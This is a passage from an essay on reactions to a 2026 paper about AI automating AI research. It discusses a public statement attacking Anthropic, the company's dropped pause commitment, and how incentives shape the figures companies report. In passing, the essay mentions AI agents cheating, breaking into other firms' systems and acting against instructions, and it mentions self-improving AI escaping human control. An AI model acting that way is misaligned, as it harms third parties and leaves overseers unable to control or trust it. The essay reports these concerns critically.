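Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had joined Bengio in addressing the UN Security Council about the recent incidents, where Altman said that "we have a choice in front of us." Bengio replies that the heads of the big companies don't act as if they believe it. The letter ends with a recruitment appeal for LawZero, so Bengio stands to gain if readers follow its advice. People who leave a company also lose their influence over it, and the company may replace them with someone less worried.

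The sharpest public attack targeted only Anthropic. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" because it warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

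The Center makes three accusations against Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. It says Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it. It says Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, in February 2026 by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally. It also says Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

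Anyone who discounts the fame of the September paper's authors has to discount the signatories' fame too. Three signatories have won the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, but that doesn't qualify them to assess a company's safety rules. Some lead other technology companies. The coalition is unusually broad. It includes both campaigners for a pause in AI development and people who want AI built as fast as possible, but they may well have signed for different reasons. An accelerationist can object to Anthropic's lobbying for regulation without fearing self-improving AI. None of the 22 authors was on the list published on 18 November, though David Krueger, a co-author of the interview study, was.

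The accusation about the changed pause commitments is the most solid of the three, because Anthropic doesn't deny the change. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a policy document in which the company argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company also argued that the careful developer would be unable to do safety research on the best systems. OpenAI can point to the model it held back in September, and Anthropic to the delay of its next training run.

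Anthropic's argument is coherent and fits the company's later calls for everyone to slow down together. But it would justify almost anything short of being the most reckless company in the race. Every developer can make the same argument about the others, so outsiders can't use it to tell whether a company is racing reluctantly or eagerly. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind and signed the November statement, says the companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem. He thinks they should just slow down if they believe the work is very dangerous.

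Geoffrey Hinton's position is milder. In November he told Channel 4 News that it was good that Anthropic was at least warning of the dangers, but he was not convinced by the argument that it should carry on in case China gets there first. He would rather slow everything down (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). In October he and Bengio had joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

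The authors disagree about what someone who believes the warning should do. This makes their agreement on the paper somewhat more impressive, since Bengio and Clark draw very different conclusions from the same danger. The disagreement may also help explain why the paper is so restrained.

### Where motives matter

Even if the company authors had signed only to raise the value of their shares, the returns to research effort would be the same, and economists can dispute Ho and Whitfill's estimates without knowing who profits from them. Hypocrisy doesn't refute the argument either, since an engineer who keeps working on a dangerous bridge may be right that it is dangerous.

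Readers have to take Anthropic's word for most figures on its own automation, and the company has a motive to report high ones because they make it look close to a very valuable breakthrough. Some suspicion is therefore reasonable until outsiders can fully check the figures.

Companies have more mixed incentives when they report danger. A company that admits its agents cheat and break into other firms' systems invites regulation and frightens customers. But companies also list risks in documents for investors, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic planned to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Jerusalem Post.

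Bengio's experience suggests that people who love their work may *under*estimate its dangers. He says he engaged in motivated reasoning, believing what he needed to believe to carry on. The same pressure presumably affects people who build AI today, so it is reasonable to be more sceptical of insiders when they predict how soon AI will automate their research than when they report that their systems act against instructions.
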